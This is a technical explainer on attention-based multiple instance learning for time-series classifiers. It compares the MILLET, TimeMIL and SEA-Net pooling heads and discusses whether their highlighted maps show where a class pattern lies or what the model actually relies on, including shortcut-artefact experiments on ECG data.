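# Attention-based multiple instance learning as an explanation of time-series classifiers: what highlighted regions do and do not show

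## Time series as bags of time points, and the two questions a highlighted region may answer

Time-series classification assigns a class to a sequence of measurements in time order. The sequence may be an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, or a household's electricity use, from which a program identifies the appliance that was running. Multiple instance learning trains a classifier on collections of items when only the collection as a whole has a label. Some recent classifiers combine the two by treating a recording as a collection of measurements. Along with the predicted class, they give each measurement a number for its importance. Drawn along the recording, these numbers form a coloured map.

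A reader may use such a map to answer two questions: where in the recording the sign of the class appears, and which part of the recording the model's prediction depends on. The two answers are often the same, and they are easy to confuse.

### One label for a whole recording

PTB-XL contains 21,837 ten-second ECGs, with labels for 23 heart conditions. Each ECG has 12 leads, simultaneous views of the heart from different angles. At 100 measurements a second, one recording has 1,000 time points, each holding 12 numbers. A label such as "left ventricular hypertrophy", a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, applies to the full ten seconds and does not mark the beats that show the condition.

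The main reason for not labelling individual time points is the effort involved. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, considered asking medical practitioners to mark the irregular patterns in ECGs but rejected the idea because the work is slow, needs expertise, and would have to be repeated for new data. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *TimeMIL*, describe the same difficulty and add that the patterns that distinguish the classes are usually short and sparse, so most time points in a positive recording look like those in a negative one.

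### The usual classifier, and where it loses time

According to Early and colleagues, most deep time-series classifiers start with a backbone, typically a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the series. For a series of t time points, the backbone produces t vectors called embeddings, z₁ to zₜ, one for each time point and in time order. Each embedding has 128 numbers in all three backbones used in their experiments (FCN, ResNet and InceptionTime).

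Next comes global average pooling, which adds up the embeddings and divides by their number:

z̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ) / t

A linear classifier then computes one score per class from this average. For class c it multiplies z̄ by a learned weight vector and adds a constant:

logit(c) = w(c) · z̄ + b(c)

These unbounded scores are the logits, and a final function turns them into probabilities.

The averaging step loses information about time. Suppose each embedding is a single number and a series has four time points. The embeddings (0, 0, 8, 0), (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) all average to 2, so the classifier gives them the same logits, although the first two contain a burst at different moments and the third contains none. Equal weighting also dilutes short patterns. If 20 of 1,000 time points carry the sign of a disease, they make up 2% of the average, and the backbone has to make their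 embeddings stand out against the other 980. Because the classifier is linear, applying its weights to each embedding separately recovers a score for each time point, but the usual output contains only class scores.

### Bags, instances and the rule that connects them

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) explains multiple instance learning with a story about a locksmith. Each member of an office staff has a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The locksmith can examine the chains but can't try the door, and nobody points out the right key. The locksmith has to use the whole chains to infer what key shape opens the lock.

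Multiple instance learning grew out of a problem in drug design. A molecule can take many shapes by rotating its internal bonds, and it works if one of those shapes fits a site on a larger molecule. The laboratory measures only whether the molecule works. The molecule is now called a bag, and each of its shapes is called an instance. For time series, the recording is the bag and its time points are the instances.

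Dietterich and colleagues tied the two levels together with a rule: a bag is positive if and only if it holds at least one positive instance. If Y is the label of the bag and y₁ to yₖ are the unseen labels of its instances, each 0 or 1, then

Y = max(y₁, …, yₖ)

A negative label means that every instance in the bag is negative, while a positive label means only that at least one instance is positive. A learner can therefore narrow down where the positive instances are, even though their locations are never marked, by ruling out patterns that also appear in negative bags.

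Some ECG classes fit the rule well, such as "contains a premature beat", which a single early beat makes true. Atrial fibrillation fits less well. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* lists its diagnostic criteria, which include irregular intervals between beats and the absence of the small P wave that normally precedes each beat. Irregularity is a relation among several beats, so it can't be a property of a single time point unless the embedding of that time point draws on several beats. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) places such cases under a "collective assumption", where more than one instance defines the label. Its example is a beach picture, which has to show both sand and water.

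Early and colleagues do not use the 1997 rule in MILLET, their framework for adding multiple instance learning to existing time-series classifiers. They want a method that works for many kinds of series, so they assume only that the order of the time points matters. The rule also covers only two classes, and many time-series datasets have more.

Chen and colleagues object that MILLET violates the rule in the multi-class case. Their own system, TimeMIL, restores it by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no problem, where a series belongs to class c if and only if at least one of its time points is positive for c. TimeMIL then outputs the class with the highest probability.

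It is unclear how much this restores. In TimeMIL, the rule shapes how the problem is stated more than how the output is computed. The final classifier receives one summary vector, to which all time points can contribute, and the computation does not ensure that a single positive time point is enough to make the series positive. Chen and colleagues also define the label of a time point in two ways. In the two-class case, it indicates whether an event of interest happened at that moment, which is a fact about the recording. In the many-class case, it indicates "a time point with significant contribution to class c", which can equally be read as a fact about the model.

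An instance can also be longer than a single time point. In *MIHT*, Esteban, Zafra and Ventura (2026) fill the bag with overlapping segments of the series and give the series the most common label among them, which is another departure from the 1997 rule.

### How attention came in

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, built on one of two established designs. The instance-level design classifies every instance and combines the scores. It shows which instances count, but earlier work had found its classifications of single instances unreliable. The embedding-level design combines the instances' embeddings and classifies the result. It tends to predict bag labels better but gives no instance scores. Ilse and colleagues kept the embedding-level design and replaced the plain average with a weighted one, in which a small two-layer network computes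 a weight for each embedding and the weights in a bag sum to 1. They proposed these attention weights as a "proxy" for instance scores. In their example with bags of handwritten digits, where a bag is positive if it contains a 9, the nines received the high weights. On a slide of colon tissue, the heatmap largely matched the cells that defined the class. They judged these maps by eye, and all their tasks had two classes. By then, other researchers had begun to apply multiple instance learning to particular kinds of time series, such as intensive-care data and human activity. MILLET, which includes attention as an option, applied it to 85 general datasets with one measured variable, and TimeMIL applied it to datasets with several.

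### Localisation, reliance and faithfulness

In the digit bags, only the nines distinguish positive bags from negative ones. A model that classifies the bags well has to use the nines, so a map that highlights them answers both questions. This is not guaranteed for hospital recordings, so the two questions need separate terms.

Localisation is agreement between the highlighted stretch and the known location of the class pattern. Measuring it requires recordings in which someone has marked or inserted the pattern. Reliance is the dependence of the model's output on a part of the input. For example, the model relies on the first second of a recording if changing that second would change the class score. Reliance is a property of the trained model, independent of any explanation. An explanation is faithful if it highlights the stretches that the output depends on and leaves the others blank.

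The term "faithfulness" comes from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. A map of time points can express only one part of that process, the model's reliance on parts of the input. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that a test of faithfulness should not use labels that people supply, because such labels reflect what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. By this standard, a high localisation score alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

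Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that "inherent interpretability" should be tested like any other claim. This applies to MILLET and TimeMIL, since both groups call their models inherently interpretable. Early and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that in some of their pooling heads, the scores of the time points directly determine the score of the series. That establishes the link between the embeddings and the output, but not which measurements shaped each embedding.

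Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and a method may be faithful enough for one model or kind of input but not for another. It is also hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as still an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may give conflicting results.

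### A model that decides by an artefact

An experiment on PTB-XL shows how localisation and faithfulness can differ. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, inserted a constant high value into the first second of one lead in half of the recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy. The inserted signal has no medical meaning, but in the training data it occurred only with this condition. They then trained a convolutional network on the altered data.

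On clean test recordings, the network had an accuracy of 0.96 and a false positive rate for hypertrophy of 0.00. When Pahde and colleagues inserted the artefact into every test recording, the false positive rate rose to 0.43, meaning that the network found hypertrophy in 43% of the recordings without hypertrophy. Overall accuracy fell only to 0.94, presumably because the artefact affects predictions for just one of the 23 conditions. The rise in false positives shows, without any map, that the network relies on the artefact. Pahde and colleagues also traced the network's output back through its layers to the input, a technique that does not involve attention, and the resulting maps gave the artefact high relevance.

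Two maps could highlight different parts of the same recording, taken from a patient who has the condition and containing the artefact as well. Map A colours the first second. Map B colours the tall deflections that hypertrophy tends to produce at each heartbeat, throughout the ten seconds. A cardiologist who has marked the signs of the disease would score map B high for localisation and map A low. But if the artefact drove the prediction, map A is faithful, and map B wrongly shows what the model relied on while looking medically sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case when people act on what they believe about a model's reasoning.

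The artefact did not change the prediction in the other 57% of recordings, so the network evidently used other features too. For some recordings, a faithful map would highlight both the artefact and the heartbeats.

Networks pick up such shortcuts easily. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a spike at the first time point of every training series in one class and left the test series unchanged. On GunPoint, a two-class dataset of hand movements, accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about the level of guessing. The spike clearly harmed performance on at least 24 of 40 two-class datasets. The researchers also measured how strongly the training error on GunPoint responded to small changes at each time point. Before they added the spike, the response was spread along the series, and afterwards it was concentrated around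 the spike.

A shortcut can also raise the test score. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs at random places in utterances labeled "happy" and in no others. The model's AUC for that class, which measures how well its scores separate happy utterances from the rest (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Whether a shortcut raises or lowers the test score depends on whether the test data share it, so a good score does not rule one out.

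The experimenters planted the artefact in all of these studies, so the results do not show how common such artefacts are in ordinary recordings. Some do occur unplanned. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech datasets, cites work on dementia detection in which cues other than speech, such as recording conditions, were strongly predictive.

Other misleading cues occupy the same part of the recording as the real feature. If most of the atrial fibrillation examples in a training set share a heart rate, a model may learn the rate instead of the irregular rhythm, according to the electrophysiology review. Rate and rhythm both depend on the spacing between beats, so a faithful map for this model could highlight the same beats a cardiologist would examine without showing that the model had learned the wrong feature.

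According to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, physicians may hesitate to act on a prediction when they cannot tell whether it rests on meaningful features of the ECG or on artefacts. Which property they need from a map depends on how they will use it. A cardiologist who wants to find abnormal beats faster needs localisation, so map B would serve well. A hospital deciding whether the model will still work with different recording equipment needs faithfulness. It could see the problem in map A but not in map B.

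## Choosing the pooling head that produces the map

The pooling head, which turns the embeddings into one score per class, determines what the numbers on the map mean. Some heads produce attention weights, which are never negative and usually are not specific to a class, while others produce contribution scores, which can count for or against a particular class. Early and colleagues take three existing backbones and replace the average pooling with one of four other heads.

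### Average pooling and MILLET's four heads

All five heads contain the same kind of linear classifier. Applied to the embedding zⱼ of a single time point j, it gives that time point a score for class c:

sⱼ(c) = w(c) · zⱼ + b(c)

Three of the heads also compute an attention weight aⱼ. To compute it, a small network reduces the embedding's 128 numbers to 8, squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1, combines them into one number and applies a sigmoid, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table lists each head's logit and the corresponding map. Σ is the sum over all t time points.

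| Head | Logit of class c | Value drawn at time point j |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | w(c) · (Σ zⱼ / t) + b(c) | w(c) · zⱼ (CAM) |
| Instance | Σ sⱼ(c) / t | sⱼ(c) |
| Attention | w(c) · (Σ aⱼzⱼ / t) + b(c) | aⱼ |
| Additive | Σ [w(c) · (aⱼzⱼ) + b(c)] / t | aⱼ × [w(c) · (aⱼzⱼ) + b(c)] |
| Conjunctive | Σ aⱼsⱼ(c) / t | aⱼsⱼ(c) |

For average pooling, applying the weights of class c to each embedding gives the class activation map (CAM). The logit is the average of the CAM values plus the constant b(c), so the CAM is an exact breakdown of the logit at the level of the embeddings. Instance pooling classifies every time point first and then averages the scores, reversing the order used in average pooling.

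Attention pooling weights the embeddings before averaging them, and its map consists of the weights alone. In the original design, described in torchmil's *Attention Pool*, a documentation page for a multiple-instance-learning library, a soft-max produces the weights. It takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the total, so the weights sum to 1 and one time point can gain weight only if others lose it. MILLET instead uses a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so all the weights in a series can be high or all can be low. Early and colleagues chose the sigmoid because a series may be long. In a series of 1,000 time points, soft-max weights would average 0.001.

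Additive pooling, which Early and colleagues adopted from work on pathology slides, multiplies each time point's embedding by its attention weight, classifies the weighted embedding, and then averages the class scores. Conjunctive pooling, which they proposed, computes the attention weight and the class score separately from the same embedding and multiplies them. It is called conjunctive because a time point makes a large contribution only if its attention weight and its class score are both large.

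For both additive and conjunctive pooling, Early and colleagues say to draw the map by multiplying the time point predictions by the attention weights. In conjunctive pooling this gives the terms that the head averages. In additive pooling the predictions already contain the attention weight, so the weight is applied twice and the map no longer averages to the logit. This can change how the time points rank. Suppose b(c) is 0, and two time points have attention weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and values of w(c) · zⱼ of 1 and 3. They add 1 and 1.5 to the sum behind the logit, but the map shows 1 and 0.75. A map for additive pooling should apply the attention weight only once.

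### A worked example

Suppose a series has four time points, and conjunctive pooling computes the following values for one class.

| Time point | Attention weight | Class score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to 1.3, and dividing by four gives a logit of 0.325. Each time point therefore adds a quarter of the contribution shown, but dividing them all by four does not change their order or sign.

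Time point 1 has the highest attention weight, but it counts against the class. Setting its contribution to zero would raise the logit to 0.55. An attention map would colour it most strongly, so a reader who took the colour as support for the class would get the direction wrong. The class scores alone would also mislead, because time point 3's score is half as strong as time point 2's, but its contribution is only a tenth as large.

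If a second class has the scores 2, −1, 0 and 0 at the same four time points, its contributions are 1.8, −0.5, 0 and 0, which again give a logit of 0.325. The two classes are tied, but time point 1 supports the second class and opposes the first, while time point 2 does the reverse. The contribution maps show this difference, but the attention map is the same for both classes.

### Heads that compute the same function

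The five formulas look like five different models. The tables of layers that Early and colleagues give for each head show, however, that the classifier is always a single linear layer. With a linear layer it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after the classification. For average and instance pooling,

Σ [w(c) · zⱼ + b(c)] / t = w(c) · (Σ zⱼ / t) + b(c)

The left side is the logit of instance pooling and the right side is the logit of average pooling. Putting aⱼzⱼ in place of zⱼ gives the same result for the other pair:

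Σ [w(c) · (aⱼzⱼ) + b(c)] / t = w(c) · (Σ aⱼzⱼ / t) + b(c)

The left side is additive pooling and the right side is attention pooling. With the same weights, the two heads in each pair return the same logits for every series and differ only in the map users read from them.

Early and colleagues describe the output of attention pooling as a general measure of importance that is not specific to any class. That is true of the attention weights, but class-specific contribution scores can be computed from the same trained model without retraining. Multiplying aⱼ by w(c) · zⱼ gives the signed contribution of time point j to class c. For a single class, this takes one dot product per time point.

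The instance map is the CAM plus the constant b(c) at every time point. Adding the constant preserves the order of the time points but can change their signs. If w(c) · zⱼ is −0.2 and b(c) is 0.5, the CAM shows the time point as evidence against the class and the instance map shows it as evidence in favour. In a map that uses one colour for support and another for opposition, a time point's colour can therefore depend on whether the constant is included.

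Conjunctive pooling is almost a member of the attention and additive pair. If ā is the average attention weight in the series, its formula becomes

logit(c) = w(c) · (Σ aⱼzⱼ / t) + ā × b(c)

The only change is that ā scales the constant. When all the attention weights in a series are close to zero, conjunctive pooling moves every logit towards zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Attention and additive pooling instead move the logits towards the constants b(c), which may favour some classes.

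Early and colleagues expect conjunctive pooling to do better for a different reason. They argue that the classifier should be more robust because it cannot rely on the attention head to alter the embeddings before classification. This argument is weak for a linear classifier, because scaling an embedding before classification and scaling its score afterwards differ only in whether the constant is also scaled. The argument would be stronger for a classifier with several layers, where none of these equalities hold in general.

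MILLET adds positional encodings to the embeddings. These are fixed patterns of numbers that mark each time point's place in the series. Early and colleagues point out that average pooling would lose this information, and instance pooling loses it too. If pⱼ is the encoding of time point j in a series of length t, averaging the scores adds w(c) · (Σ pⱼ / t) to the logit, which is the same amount for every series of that length. The prediction therefore does not use position, but the map still contains the term w(c) · pⱼ at every time point, and this pattern is the same in every series. In the heads with attention, the weights depend on position, so the encoding can affect the prediction.

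### How far the reported accuracies agree

If two heads compute the same function, they should reach about the same accuracy. Early and colleagues trained all the combinations on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series classification problems. Each model is an ensemble of five networks with different starting weights, and each figure below is a model's average accuracy over the 85 datasets.

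| Head | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Instance | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| Attention | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.827 |
| Additive | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| Conjunctive | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.846 |

Average and instance pooling score within 0.002 of each other on every backbone, even though the models with average pooling lack some of MILLET's other changes. Attention and additive pooling score within 0.001 of each other on ResNet and InceptionTime, but on FCN attention pooling scores 0.781 and additive pooling 0.835.

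The formulas cannot explain this gap. The two heads have the same number of parameters and receive the same positional encodings. Early and colleagues also used the same random seeds for all models, so the two heads could have trained identically in exact arithmetic. Their paper does not explain the gap.

The low mean accuracy of FCN with attention probably comes from a few datasets on which it did very badly. When Early and colleagues ranked all their models and competitors on each dataset, FCN had an average rank of 14.9 with attention and 15.1 with average pooling, where lower is better, so attention did no worse on a typical dataset. Its AUC was also close to that of additive pooling, at 0.927 against 0.933, so its class scores still separated the series about as well. The accuracy gap is absent on WebTraffic, a synthetic dataset by the same researchers, where FCN scored 0.820 with attention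 and 0.814 with additive pooling, a difference of three test series out of 500.

The cause could be an implementation that departs from the published tables or training runs that went wrong. Someone could check by using the released code to load one set of trained weights into both heads and compare the logits. If the logits differ, the likely cause is the implementation; otherwise it is the training. Until someone runs this check, the 0.781 is poor evidence that attention pooling is a less accurate design.

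### Three faults of conjunctive pooling, and SEA-Net's changes

In *SEA-Net*, Rehman and Mondal (2026) aimed to build a classifier that fits on a microcontroller and still produces a map. They kept MILLET's division into backbone and pooling head, but designed a much smaller backbone and modified conjunctive pooling to correct three faults they saw in it.

One fault is that a single attention weight serves all classes, although a time point may matter for one class and not for another. Their class-wise conjunctive pooling computes a separate weight aⱼ(c) for each class. The contribution and the logit are then

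eⱼ(c) = aⱼ(c) × sⱼ(c)

logit(c) = Σ eⱼ(c) / t

The change only requires widening the attention network's last layer, which adds 81 parameters for ten classes. The fault is milder than it sounds, because the class scores in ordinary conjunctive pooling already differ by class, as the tied classes in the worked example show. But a shared weight forces every class's map to follow the same attention profile, so a time point with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to any class.

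Rehman and Mondal also object that the sigmoid weights have no fixed total, so the size of the logit can depend on the length of the series. Soft-max conjunctive pooling replaces the sigmoid with a soft-max over time. If rⱼ(c) is the raw attention score, then

αⱼ(c) = exp(rⱼ(c) / τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ(c) / τ)

logit(c) = Σ αⱼ(c) × sⱼ(c)

and the map shows the products αⱼ(c) × sⱼ(c). The temperature τ is a positive number that the model learns. A large τ brings the weights close to a plain average, and a small τ concentrates them on the time points with the highest raw scores.

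As evidence that length matters, they note that series in the UCR archive range from 15 to 2,844 time points. But the lengths differ mostly between datasets, and they train a separate model for each dataset, assuming in their formulation that its series are equally long. The objection matters more when one model must handle recordings of different lengths.

Under soft-max, the weight a short pattern receives also depends on the rest of the series and on the temperature τ that the model learns. Suppose one time point has a raw score of 3, all the others have 0, and τ is 1. That point receives 17% of the weight in a series of 100 time points and 2% in a series of 1,000. If τ falls to 0.3, its share in the longer series rises to 96%.

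The remaining fault is the dilution of short patterns already familiar from average pooling. Top-k conjunctive pooling starts from the class-wise contributions and averages only the largest. With κ as the fraction to keep, it takes

m = κt, rounded up

logit(c) = (sum of the m largest eⱼ(c)) / m

Rehman and Mondal set κ to 0.1 in their main model, which keeps 101 of the 1,008 time points in a WebTraffic series. For example, if 20 of 1,000 time points each contribute 5 and the rest contribute nothing, averaging over all of them gives a logit of 0.1, while averaging over the top 100 gives 1.0. At κ = 1 the head is identical to class-wise pooling, so one can measure the effect of the selection by changing only κ.

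Top-k pooling affects the map because it selects contributions by signed value. Strong evidence against a class therefore has no effect on that class's logit as long as enough other time points have higher values. In the worked example, κ = 0.5 keeps the contributions 2.0 and 0.2, drops the −0.9 at time point 1, and gives a logit of 1.1.

It is unclear whether the map still shows the discarded value. In Rehman and Mondal's formula, the map contains the contributions of all time points. A caption in their appendix also calls it the full map, but adds that it is exactly zero wherever the head used no evidence. The formula and the claim about zeros cannot both be right in general, because a map drawn by the formula would colour time point 1 although that point played no part in the logit. To avoid this, a user can mark the m time points selected for the class or blank out the rest.

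The selection also affects training, because the error signal for each class passes back only through the selected time points. Training doesn't directly constrain the values at the other time points, except to keep them below the selected ones. This is another reason not to interpret colours outside the selection.

Rehman and Mondal tried four more heads, including a dual-stream head that blends class-wise pooling with a second set of weights, based on each time point's similarity to the strongest one. Training could have reduced this head to class-wise pooling by setting the blend to ignore the second set of weights, but it did not. The dual-stream head was the worst they tested, with WebTraffic accuracies between 0.556 and 0.860 on four backbones.

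### TimeMIL's class token

In MILLET's heads, the attention weight of a time point depends only on that time point's embedding. Chen and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because time points in a series depend on one another. The criticism applies to the pooling step more than to the whole model, since a convolutional backbone has already combined neighbouring measurements. TimeMIL's pooling head lets every time point exchange information with every other one.

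TimeMIL's backbone, a version of InceptionTime, produces an embedding of 128 numbers for each time point. The head places one more vector, the class token, alongside these embeddings to collect information from them. The class token does not correspond to any moment in the recording, and it starts from the same learned values for every series.

The head then adds a positional encoding. MILLET uses a fixed pattern for this. TimeMIL computes its encoding by filtering the embeddings with three sets of wavelets, which are short wave shapes whose width and shift the model learns. Narrow wavelets respond to brief changes and wide ones to slower changes, so the encoding carries information about frequency as well as time.

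Next comes a self-attention layer. From each vector, including the class token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one vector with the keys of all the others, turns the results into weights with a soft-max, and uses those weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the vectors, and d is the length of a key. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. These heads are unrelated to the pooling head. For 1,000 time points, a full set of comparisons covers about a million pairs, and Chen and colleagues use an approximation in which the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the series.

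TimeMIL repeats the encoding and the self-attention once, with separate weights. After the second layer it discards the time point vectors and passes only the class token to the final classifier. For the map, Chen and colleagues take the weights with which the class token attends to the time points:

A = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d)

where q is the class token's query and K now holds only the keys of the time points. The weights sum to 1 over the series. There is one such set for each head in each layer, so whoever draws a single map has to select one or average several.

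Like the weights in attention pooling, TimeMIL's attention weights have no sign and are not specific to a class. In attention pooling with a linear classifier, multiplying each weight by w(c) · zⱼ recovers the missing information. TimeMIL has no equally simple method. Its weights control how much of each time point's value vector enters the class token, but which class this favors depends on the content of that vector and on how the class token is processed afterward. The vectors in the second layer also contain information from other parts of the series, which makes it harder to link a weight to the measurements at that time point.

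### Accuracy and cost

In Early and colleagues' UCR results, replacing average pooling with conjunctive pooling raised mean accuracy from 0.841 ± 0.009 to 0.846 ± 0.009. The backbone mattered more, since moving from FCN to InceptionTime with average pooling raised accuracy by 0.025. On InceptionTime, conjunctive pooling matched or beat average pooling on 48 of the 85 datasets.

The pooling head may not account for all of this small gain, because the MILLET models also have positional encodings, dropout (randomly switching off values during training to prevent overfitting) and a different treatment of the ends of the series. Early and colleagues added the components one at a time on the three datasets where MILLET had improved most. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, rose from 0.867 to 0.929. The new pooling head accounted for 0.009 of the increase, padding the series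 with its boundary values instead of zeros for 0.022, and combining five networks for 0.016. They acknowledge that the order in which they added the components may have affected these shares.

The training schedule can also affect the score more than the choice of head does. Rehman and Mondal retrained MILLET with its released model code on a shorter schedule and scored 0.827 on the UCR datasets, compared with the published 0.845 for single networks. This difference of 0.018 is more than three times the gain from conjunctive pooling.

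Their results do not show that correcting the three faults makes a classifier more accurate. They fitted several heads to one larger backbone and trained each combination once under the same settings. Accuracy on the UCR datasets was 0.830 with additive pooling, 0.829 with class-wise, 0.824 with conjunctive and 0.813 with soft-max. On WebTraffic, ordinary conjunctive pooling was the most accurate at 0.954, and soft-max pooling was the least accurate of these four at 0.880. They did not test top-k pooling on this backbone. On their two small backbones, top-k pooling was 0.016 and 0.029 more accurate than class-wise pooling on WebTraffic, but their main model's accuracy varied by 0.032 between training runs, and they do not present the difference as an accuracy gain. They argue for top-k pooling based on how well its map ranks the time points of planted patterns.

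Chen and colleagues report larger differences on 26 datasets with several measured variables:

| Head | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.715 |
| Maximum pooling | 0.719 |
| Attention | 0.739 |
| Conjunctive | 0.746 |
| TimeMIL without positional encoding | 0.761 |
| TimeMIL | 0.774 |

Maximum pooling keeps the largest value of each embedding dimension instead of the average. TimeMIL outperforms attention pooling by 0.035, and by 0.022 without any positional encoding, so most of the advantage comes from the class token and the self-attention layers. A fixed encoding of the kind MILLET uses added only 0.002.

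MILLET's heads add few parameters and little running time. The attention network adds 1,041 parameters, an increase of 0.2% to 0.4% depending on the backbone, and instance pooling adds none. Early and colleagues measured running times for InceptionTime on Fish, a medium-sized dataset with 463 time points per series. Conjunctive pooling increased the time for one prediction from 7.50 to 8.05 milliseconds, or about 7%, and training took 6% longer. These times include producing the map.

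The alternative in the comparison was SHAP, a general method that estimates the importance of each input by running the model many times with different parts left out. With 500 runs per explanation, SHAP took 6.5 seconds for a single series, more than 800 times as long as conjunctive pooling took to produce a prediction and its map. The delay hardly matters for a handful of recordings, but 100,000 recordings would take about seven and a half days with SHAP, compared with about 13 minutes with conjunctive pooling.

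### What speaks for each head

A team that already has a classifier with average pooling can keep it, because the CAM requires no retraining and breaks down the logit as exactly as instance pooling would. Instance pooling is the simplest choice for a new model, and Early and colleagues recommend it when speed matters or when there are very many time points or classes. But it has no separate way to down-weight the background, so the classifier must score every irrelevant time point near zero.

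There is little reason to plot the weights of attention pooling on their own, because they did poorly in MILLET's removal tests and the same model can supply signed contributions. Additive pooling gives those contributions directly, provided the user applies the attention weight only once. Conjunctive pooling had the highest mean accuracy on the UCR datasets, though the margin is too small to decide the choice of head. The values in its map, as published, average exactly to the logit, so it is a sensible default for a new model with one measured variable.

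Class-wise pooling is worth its few extra parameters if users will compare the maps of several classes for the same recording. Soft-max pooling suits recordings of varying length, although it was less accurate on the larger backbone in Rehman and Mondal's comparison. Top-k pooling suits tasks in which a short event decides the class. It works less well when the label depends on the whole recording, as with a rhythm that must be irregular throughout, because the logit is then computed without most of what a cardiologist would check.

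TimeMIL has the best accuracy figures for data with several variables. Its map gives one weight per time point for all variables together, so in a 12-lead ECG it could highlight a moment but not a lead. Chen and colleagues leave relations between variables to future work. The map also doesn't show whether a highlighted stretch counted for or against the predicted class, so a user who needs to know that would have to add another explanation method.

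## Reading the map: from a highlighted time point back to the signal

With instance or conjunctive pooling, the values in a contribution map average exactly to the class logit. Each value belongs to an embedding that combines measurements from a stretch of the recording, so a user has to work out which measurements could have produced the colour at a given time point before drawing a conclusion about the signal.

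### An exact split among embeddings

The filters in the FCN backbone, proposed in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016), move along the series one time point at a time, and zeros added at the ends keep the output as long as the input. Embedding 500 therefore lines up with measurement 500, and plotting software can colour the measurement with the embedding's contribution. But the embedding also depends on neighbouring measurements. The paper presented the CAM as a way to find "the contributing region in the raw data", and the review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) likewise describes it as highlighting the parts of the input that contributed most. Both descriptions go further than the calculation, which gives the contributions of embeddings rather than of individual measurements.

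Let eⱼ be the contribution of time point j to one class. In a convolutional network,

eⱼ = f(xⱼ₋ₗ, …, xⱼ₊ᵣ)

where the x values are measurements, and l and r are the numbers of earlier and later measurements that can influence the embedding. The function f contains non-linear steps, and in general there is no unique way to divide its result among the measurements. Suppose an embedding responds only when two heartbeats come unusually close together. Neither beat produces the response alone, so any division of the credit between them is a convention.

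The map can also colour the wrong time point. Suppose the series is 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 and the backbone's only filter copies the previous measurement, so that zⱼ = xⱼ₋₁. With average pooling, a class weight of 1 and no constant, the contributions are 0, 0, 0, 6, 0 and the logit is 1.2. The map colours time point 4, but the spike is at time point 3. Setting measurement 3 to zero would reduce the logit to zero, while changing measurement 4 would not affect the coloured contribution.

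Training does little to prevent such shifts. The training error depends only on the class scores of the series, which average the contributions regardless of where they occur. Shifting all contributions ten time points later therefore barely changes the error, except through effects near the ends of the series.

### How far an embedding reaches

The receptive field is the stretch of input that can influence one embedding. Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *InceptionTime*, give a formula for its length R in a network with d layers, whose filters have lengths k₁ to k_d and move one time point at a time:

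R = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) + … + (k_d − 1)

According to *Classification of chaotic time series with deep learning* (2019), FCN has three layers with filter lengths 8, 5 and 3. Its receptive field is therefore 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 time points. ResNet repeats this group of layers three times, which gives 40 time points. InceptionTime has six modules, each applying filters of lengths 10, 20 and 40 in parallel. The longest filter determines the receptive field, which is 1 + 6 × 39 = 235 time points.

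SEA-Net uses dilated filters, which skip measurements at regular intervals. A filter with k weights and dilation δ spans (k − 1)δ + 1 time points. Rehman and Mondal illustrate this with a five-weight filter that spans 65 time points at dilation 16. The figure of 65 applies to one narrow filter in one layer. For the whole network, each layer adds (k − 1)δ, and the widest filters have 23 weights. The main model starts with a filter of length 7, followed by four blocks with dilations 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each block contains two layers of the wide filters, so

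R = 1 + 6 + 2 × 22 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 667

The table compares these lengths with the 1,008 time points of a WebTraffic series, which represents one week at ten-minute intervals.

| Backbone | Receptive field in time points | Duration in WebTraffic | Share of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 14 | 2.3 hours | 1.4% |
| ResNet | 40 | 6.7 hours | 4% |
| InceptionTime | 235 | 39 hours | 23% |
| SEA-Net, four blocks | 667 | 4.6 days | 66% |
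| SEA-Net, six blocks | 2,075 | longer than the week | 100% |

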